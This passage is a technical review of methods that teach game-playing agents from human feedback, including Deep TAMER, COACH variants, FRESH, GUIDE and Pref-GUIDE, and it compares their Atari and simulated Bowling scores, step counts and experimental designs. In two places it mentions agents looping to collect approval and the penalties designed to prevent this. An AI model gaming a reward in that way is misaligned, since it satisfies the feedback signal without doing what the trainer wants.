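Several later programs solved the problem of delayed points without a human trainer. *RUDDER* trains a second network to read a whole game and predict the final score at every step. The learner immediately receives each change in the prediction as its reward. Suppose the network predicts 15 points before the figure releases the ball, 22 after a well-placed release and 30 after the right spin. The release then earns a reward of 7 and the spin 8, long before the game awards any points. These changes, with a small correction at the end, add up to the real score, so the best policy stays the same.

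Like RUDDER, a human trainer can reward a good throw in Bowling before the points appear, but RUDDER's second network needs many complete games to learn which moments matter. After 200 million frames (50 million time steps if the agent acts on every fourth frame), a program using RUDDER scored considerably higher on Bowling than the same program without it.

*Agent57* (2020) presented the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari collection. The program trains 32 policies that differ in how they weigh the game's points against a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They also have different discount factors, so some give more weight to distant rewards, as Bowling requires. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Agent57 scored 34 points on Bowling after a billion frames, no better than random play, and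 240 after 90 billion. At 20 steps a second, 90 billion frames would take more than 35 years.

Kapturowski and colleagues then built MEME, a successor that needs less data. MEME trains all of its policies on each piece of experience, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had collected it. MEME also reuses stored experience more often. It scored 261.8 on Bowling after 200 million frames, close to the maximum of 270. In a version of the test where the game sometimes ignores the agent's chosen action, MEME scored 264.7 after 200 million frames but 212.7 after a billion, with large differences between runs.

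Programs trained on fewer frames have also improved on Bowling, though less. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports scores after 10 million frames of about 59 for its own program, MR.Q, and about 101 for DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it. PPO, an older standard program, scored 40.1 after 40 million frames in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

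| Program | Time steps | Bowling score | Steps compared with a Deep TAMER session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | 18,000 | About 180 | 1 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.5 million | About 101 | 140 times |
| MR.Q | 2.5 million | About 59 | 140 times |
| PPO | 10 million | 40.1 | 560 times |
| MEME | 50 million | 261.8 | 2,800 times |
| Agent57 | 22.5 billion | 240.3 | 1.25 million times |

The table counts one step for every four frames, except for Deep TAMER, whose steps come from the length of the session.

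Deep TAMER therefore outscored only the programs of its time. Deep reinforcement learning has since mastered Bowling, so the earlier scores of 35 to 70 points are not the limit of learning from points. Deep TAMER's saving in steps has held up much better. MEME needed 2,800 times as many steps as Deep TAMER for its near-perfect score, and the programs that used 140 times as many scored far below Deep TAMER.

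No study has yet compared the methods after equal numbers of steps. The usual test of data efficiency on Atari allows 100,000 steps, which would take 83 minutes at the speed of the Bowling sessions, and its 26 games do not include Bowling. Kapturowski and colleagues note that such a low limit encourages researchers to concentrate on games in which an agent easily finds rewards by chance. A program like MR.Q acts at random for its first 10,000 steps, which is more than half of an 18,000-step session. It would almost certainly score lower than Deep TAMER on Bowling, although the difference might be smaller in a game that awards points every few seconds.

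### Deep COACH had no such opponent

Arumugam and colleagues wrote that their method avoids the large amounts of time and data typical of deep learning. But they compared it only with other methods that learn from a trainer, so they did not measure how much data a program would have needed to learn without a trainer.

The researchers could have tested such a program quickly on the gold-block task, because the computer already kept a score that they only had to pass to a DQN. The room was small and the episodes were short, so the DQN might have learned the task in a few thousand steps. It would probably still have needed more data than an agent with a human trainer, which needed only a few episodes, but perhaps ten times as much rather than thousands of times as much.

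Pretraining matters more in the patrol task than in Bowling because the encoder had learned from 20 times as many images as a patrol run had time steps. A fair test would give the DQN the same frozen encoder, so that the two methods differ only in where their feedback comes from. The pretraining images would then add the same amount to both methods' totals and wouldn't affect the comparison of live steps.

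The count of fewer than a hundred signals also understates the human effort because it excludes the trainers' warm-up runs and the tuning beforehand.

### Judging clips instead of live play

In the method Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, a person can also teach a program without a score, by comparing pairs of short clips of its behaviour. A model fitted to the person's choices then supplies the reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning program, as in chatbot training.

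Arumugam and colleagues say that learning from comparisons of clips takes hundreds or thousands of human judgements, the same range as a Deep TAMER session on Bowling. Warnell and colleagues say the agent practises for around 10 million time steps, about 560 times as many as in their own sessions. Live human reward has therefore been shown to need fewer time steps than comparing clips, but not fewer judgements.

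Deep TAMER needs fewer steps than Christiano and colleagues' method because it only has to predict the trainer's signals, and learning ends once the predictions are right. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the judgements only replace the missing score, so the program still has to discover which actions lead to high reward later on. That search takes up most of the steps.

An agent that maximises predicted reward over the long run may reach a good result in a way its trainer never thought of, whereas the Deep TAMER agent depends on the trainer to praise the steps leading there. Comparing clips also removes the problem of delayed button presses, because the person can take as long as she likes and her choice refers to a whole clip.

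Which method is more practical depends on how fast the machine runs. At 20 steps a second, 10 million steps on a physical robot would take almost six days, far longer than Deep TAMER's 15 minutes. In a simulator that runs a thousand steps a second, the same practice takes less than three hours, and nobody needs to be present for most of that time. The person could still spend longer than in a live session. If each clip lasts a second and a half, watching both clips in each of a thousand comparisons takes 50 minutes, not counting the time spent deciding.

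Warnell and colleagues did not run the two methods side by side, and Arumugam and colleagues only suspected that their method would need less data. A direct test on Bowling would give two groups of trainers the same number of minutes, with one group pressing buttons during live play and the other comparing clips. Reporting the final score, the number of judgements and the number of steps would show how much simulator practice makes up for not watching live.

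## Have the results held with other trainers, games and actions?

Ten other people taught Deep TAMER to play Atari Bowling, though their agents may not have bowled as well as the original ones. In later studies with 50 trainers and continuous actions, Deep TAMER did only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning in Bowling, and no better in a harder game. The best-performing methods combined a person's feedback with the game's own reward.

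### Ten more trainers on Atari Bowling

Sow and Taylor came closest to repeating the original Bowling study. In their experiment, Deep TAMER beat Deep COACH and their own variant of COACH. After a few games, the Deep TAMER agents averaged more than 100 points, compared with 35 to 70 for the deep reinforcement-learning programs that Warnell and colleagues cited. Sow and Taylor plotted the final scores without stating them, so it is unclear how close their agents came to the original study's score of about 180.

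Their settings favoured Deep TAMER in this game, because they gave it the credit window of 0.2 to 4 seconds that Warnell and colleagues had chosen for Bowling. They used the same window in Minecraft, where a program supplied the feedback. Such a long window probably spread each signal over many irrelevant moves in Minecraft, and their own variant reached the gold block in the fewest steps.

The variant, Deep VR-COACH (for "variance-reduced"), comes from a different reading of COACH. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the log probability of the action at time step $t$, and $h_t$ for the feedback at that step. If the weights stay fixed until the end of an episode, COACH's total update can be regrouped by action:

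$$\sum_t h_t \sum_{k \le t} \lambda^{t-k} g_k = \sum_t g_t\,\big(h_t + \lambda h_{t+1} + \lambda^2 h_{t+2} + \dots\big)$$

The right side is the update rule of REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm, with feedback as the reward and the trace decay $\lambda$ as the discount factor. Sow and Taylor concluded that COACH can also be seen as treating feedback as reward.

They then added a critic $V(s)$, which estimates the discounted sum of future feedback, and replaced the trainer's signal in the update with

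$$\delta = h + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The agent can now learn while the trainer is silent. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and an action takes the agent from a state worth 0.5 to one worth 0.8, $\delta$ is about 0.29, so the action becomes more likely even though the trainer pressed no button.

The drawback is that silence counts as a reward of zero. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 1 for a good throw and zero afterwards. If the trainer is satisfied and gives no signal, $\delta$ is −1, the same as if she had pressed "bad" when the critic predicted zero. The deep version limits this problem by storing only windows that end in a signal, so at most nine silent steps count for each press.

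Sow and Taylor's Mountain Car test could not reveal this weakness because a program, rather than a person, gave the feedback on every action. Over 30 runs, the simple version of their method ended with an average reward of about −120, compared with −140 for COACH and −150 for TAMER.

### What changes when people judge recorded games

Xiao and colleagues collected feedback outside the live session, as EXPAND later did. In their method, FRESH, a program first plays 100 games by choosing actions at random, and a person judges recordings of them, starting with the highest-scoring game. They initially collected 500 signals for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, then asked for more after every 30 games of training. The person gave about five "bad" signals for every "good" one.

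Each signal refers to a particular screen or action, so FRESH needs no credit window. A feedback network learns the probability $f_a$ that action $a$ is the best one in a state. Its loss is $-\log f_a$ if the person judged the action "good" and $-\log(1-f_a)$ if they judged it "bad". When $f_a$ is 0.4, "good" gives a loss of 0.92 and "bad" a loss of 0.51. This assumes that every state has exactly one best action, which is doubtful in Bowling while the ball is rolling towards the pins, because several actions may do equally well.

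The network makes ten predictions for each screen, using ten sets of final layers that learn from different random samples of the feedback. FRESH ignores the prediction if the ten disagree too much. The agent itself is a Double DQN, which learns from this reward:

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{action}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{state}}$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the agent takes the predicted best action, $r_{\text{state}}$ is 1 if the network classifies the next screen as good, and each is otherwise 0.

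The test for disagreement is flawed because its result depends on how the actions are numbered. Xiao and colleagues compute the standard deviation of the ten predicted action numbers. Suppose "nothing" is 1, "up" is 2, "down" is 3 and "bowl" is 4. If five predictions are "nothing" and five are "up", the standard deviation is 0.53, and FRESH accepts the prediction because it is below the limit of 1. If five are "nothing" and five are "bowl", it is 1.58, and FRESH rejects the prediction, although the predictions are evenly split in both cases. The flaw may have had little effect in practice, since FRESH accepted about 97 percent of the action predictions in Bowling.

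FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling over five runs, compared with a Double DQN's best published score of 70.5. In Skiing, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, it averaged about −4,400, the same as the professional game tester. Taking the action that the feedback network predicted as best gave a lower score in Skiing, so the game's own reward helped there.

The Bowling score is close to Deep TAMER's, which was about 180, so the game's reward added little to what a live trainer had already achieved. It was also a small part of the reward the agent received. If the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, as DQN does, it makes 50 choices in a turn of 200 frames. Following the predicted best action each time earns 10, while the game's clipped reward is at most 1 at a time.

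Xiao and colleagues penalized the agent whenever the screen barely changed from one moment to the next, to keep it from collecting approval in a loop.

Judging recordings gives the person time to think and lets her skip the rest of a game once she has given enough feedback. However, she no longer sees her feedback change the agent's behaviour. FRESH retrains the feedback network only after 300 new signals, whereas Deep TAMER updates after each one. The agent also needs further practice to learn a policy from the predicted feedback.

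### Choosing from a continuous range

The original Deep TAMER predicts the trainer's feedback for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. This does not work if the action is a steering angle or a position, because there are infinitely many to compare. *CREW* presents a continuous version, c-Deep TAMER, with two networks. The critic $F_\phi(s,a)$ takes the screen image and an action as inputs and predicts the trainer's feedback. The actor $A_\theta(s)$ takes the screen image and outputs an action.

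The critic learns to match the trainer's signals, much as $\hat{H}$ does in Deep TAMER. The actor learns to output actions for which the critic predicts high feedback, by following the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta F_\phi(s, A_\theta(s)) = \nabla_a F_\phi(s,a)\Big|_{a=A_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta A_\theta(s)$$

The first factor gives the direction in which to change the action, and the second gives the change to the actor's weights that moves the action that way. Suppose the actor releases the ball at position 0.40, and the critic predicts feedback of 0.30 there and 0.32 at 0.41. The update then moves the release point toward 0.41. The agent also adds a small random amount to each action so that it tries nearby alternatives.

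This design resembles DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG's critic predicts the long-term return from the game's reward, while c-Deep TAMER's critic predicts only the trainer's immediate feedback.

Continuous actions make a trainer's job harder in one respect, because she can judge only a few of the possible actions and the critic has to predict her feedback on the rest. If she has praised release points at 0.4 and 0.5, the critic may predict even more praise at 0.9, and the actor will move towards 0.9 until she presses "bad". An agent with four separate actions has far fewer untested choices.

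Neither CREW nor the related paper on GUIDE mentions pretraining an autoencoder. If their networks started from scratch, the trainers' feedback also had to train the image-processing layers, which the original Deep TAMER avoided by pretraining them.

### Fifty people and three games

In *CREW*, 50 people without special training each trained c-Deep TAMER agents on three games, spending 5 minutes on Bowling and 10 minutes on each of the others. They watched a short instruction video before each game and also took 10 minutes of tests of reaction speed and spatial reasoning. The agents learned from images. The researchers compared them with DDPG and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), another algorithm for continuous actions. Both learned from the game's reward for the same length of time.

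The Bowling game differs from the Atari version. Each action describes a whole throw with three numbers: the release position, how far the ball rolls before it turns, and the direction of the turn. Every roll starts with ten pins, and the agent immediately receives a point for each pin it hits, so ten rolls can earn at most 100 points.

In Find Treasure, the agent explores a maze and can see only the parts it has already visited. In Hide-and-Seek, it chases another character that runs away according to fixed rules. In both games, the agent picks the next point to go to, and ordinary navigation software takes it there. An episode lasts at most 15 seconds. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for finding the treasure or catching the other character.

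For the 15 people with the highest test scores, the results were:

| Game | Minutes of feedback | c-Deep TAMER compared with DDPG and SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | About 10 points higher on average |
| Find Treasure | 10 | Learned faster |
| Hide-and-Seek | 10 | About the same |

Averaging over all 50 people led to similar conclusions, but the agents did worse, most noticeably in Find Treasure. The table therefore shows results from people who did well on the tests, not from typical trainers.

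The Bowling result may also be partly due to the number of updates. c-Deep TAMER updated its networks about 1,358 times on average, compared with 600 times for DDPG and SAC. In the other two games, all three methods made between 1,100 and 1,250 updates. A fair test would give DDPG and SAC as many updates as c-Deep TAMER.

A lead of 10 points is far smaller than the gap of more than 100 points between Deep TAMER and the deep reinforcement-learning programs of 2017. The simpler game probably explains much of the difference. A program can easily connect its choices with the points when it gets the score after every roll and makes only one choice per throw.

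Find Treasure is harder for a trainer to judge because she sees the same partly hidden maze as the agent and cannot know which direction is right until the treasure comes into view. She can reward the agent for exploring new areas and penalise it for turning back, but TAMER's assumption that the trainer can foresee the consequences of an action only partly holds. In Hide-and-Seek, the target also moves, so a move that looked good when she began to react may look bad by the time she presses the button.

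### Feedback at every moment

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) changed both how people give feedback and how the agent uses it. Instead of pressing buttons, the trainer moves a mouse pointer over a window, and the pointer's position gives a score between −1 and +1 at every time step. The trainer can express degrees of approval and doesn't have to decide when to press, but has to keep paying attention because the pointer gives a score even when the trainer forgets about it.

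GUIDE assumes a constant delay of 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the other games. If the trainer's score at second 10 in Bowling is 0.6, GUIDE applies that score to what the agent was doing at second 8. Zhang and colleagues chose these delays after trying the system themselves. This is simpler than a credit window, but if a trainer reacts more slowly than the assumed delay, GUIDE will apply the scores to the wrong moments.

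The agent adds the score to the game's reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{game}}$$

DDPG then learns from the sum with a discount factor of 0.99. Delayed signals hurt this kind of reward shaping in the grid experiments of *DQN-TAMER*, and GUIDE tries to correct for the delay by shifting the signals. The maze games happen to discourage the agent from looping to collect praise, because each step subtracts 1 point and earns at most 1 point of praise, while reaching the target earns 10. A game without a penalty per step might need another safeguard.

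While the person gives feedback, another network learns to predict her scores from the screen and the action. It trains on four out of every five recorded episodes and uses the fifth to check for overfitting. When she stops, the network's predictions replace her scores, and the agent keeps learning. Unlike DQN-TAMER, GUIDE does not phase the predictions out.

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE with 50 adults who had no experience of the games or the algorithms. They describe 10 minutes of feedback followed by 10 minutes without it, but a later paper using the same data reports 5 minutes of feedback for Bowling. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than DDPG's alone and up to 50 percent higher than c-Deep TAMER's. GUIDE also reached the level of the ordinary reinforcement-learning programs in half the time. Averaged over all 50 people, it led c-Deep TAMER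 by up to 40 percentage points.

In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. Human feedback therefore helped most in games where reward was rare and the agent had to explore. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents uncovered the maze faster than DDPG's, but the two explored at a similar rate by the end of training.

DDPG is the more informative comparison, because GUIDE uses the same learning program and adds human feedback. c-Deep TAMER differs from GUIDE in using buttons, ignoring the game's reward and considering only immediate feedback, so we can't tell which of these differences caused its lower scores. The comparison probably wasn't careless, since one of the GUIDE researchers, Nicholas Waytowich, also co-wrote the original Deep TAMER paper.

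The experiment also doesn't show how much the learned stand-in helped. Zhang and colleagues gave examples of its predictions on new episodes, but they did not test an agent that continued on the game's reward alone after the same 10 minutes of guidance, so some of the later improvement might have happened without the stand-in.

### Turning scores into comparisons

A stand-in network trained to reproduce a person's scores is affected when her standards change. If she gives 0.6 for exploring a corridor in the second minute and 0.1 for the same behaviour in the ninth, a network that sees only the screen and the action will predict a score in between. Pref-GUIDE, by Ji and Chen, keeps GUIDE's live phase but changes how the stand-in learns.

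Each stored example is a short stretch of play with the person's score. Pref-GUIDE compares every pair among the ten examples in a five-second window, 45 pairs in all. If two scores differ by less than 5 percent of the range, it counts the pair as a tie. With scores from −1 to +1, the limit is 0.1, so 0.50 ties with 0.45 but beats 0.30. The window then moves forward by one example.

From the comparisons, a network learns a reward $r$ for each stretch of play. It assumes that the person prefers stretch A to stretch B with probability

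$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If the rewards are 0.5 and 0, this probability is 62 percent. Training changes the rewards to make the recorded preferences more likely. If a trainer becomes stricter and lowers all her scores by 0.3, the comparisons between stretches she judged by the same standard don't change.

In 10 minutes, a person gives about 1,200 scores, which Pref-GUIDE turns into about 54,000 comparisons. Only about 10,800 of these are different pairs, because the windows overlap. The comparisons use the person's feedback differently but add no new judgements, so they don't replace collecting more feedback.

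Ji and Chen recruited no new trainers but used the scores and partly trained agents from the GUIDE study. They then let the agents continue training without a person for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. For the 15 people with the highest test scores, Pref-GUIDE did better than GUIDE in all three games. For all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparing scores given within a few seconds of each other can correct for a slow change in a person's scoring standard, but not for a person who is distracted or gives scores almost at random.

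Performance dropped when Ji and Chen drew comparisons from the whole session instead of from short windows. This fits the idea that people's standards change during training, although a better test would be to have people score the same recording early and late in a session. Removing the rule about ties also made the agents worse.

Pref-GUIDE Voting, the other version of Pref-GUIDE, has all 50 reward networks vote on every pair. A vote is 1 if the network prefers stretch A, 0 if it prefers B and 0.5 if it has no clear preference. The pair's label is the average vote, so if 35 networks prefer A, 10 prefer B and 5 have no clear preference, the label is 0.75. A final network learns from these labels and supplies the reward.

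Voting did best in all three games, both for the 15 people and for all 50. In the two maze games, it beat a DDPG agent whose programmed reward encouraged exploration and closeness to the target. Zhang and colleagues had described that reward as an upper bound for their method. Training one network on everyone's comparisons did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the maze games, where Ji and Chen think people's conflicting standards did more harm.

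Voting takes a lot of human time, however. Fifty people each giving 10 minutes of feedback on one maze game spend more than eight hours in total. Teaching an agent a new task this way would require a group of trainers, whereas a Deep TAMER session needs one person.
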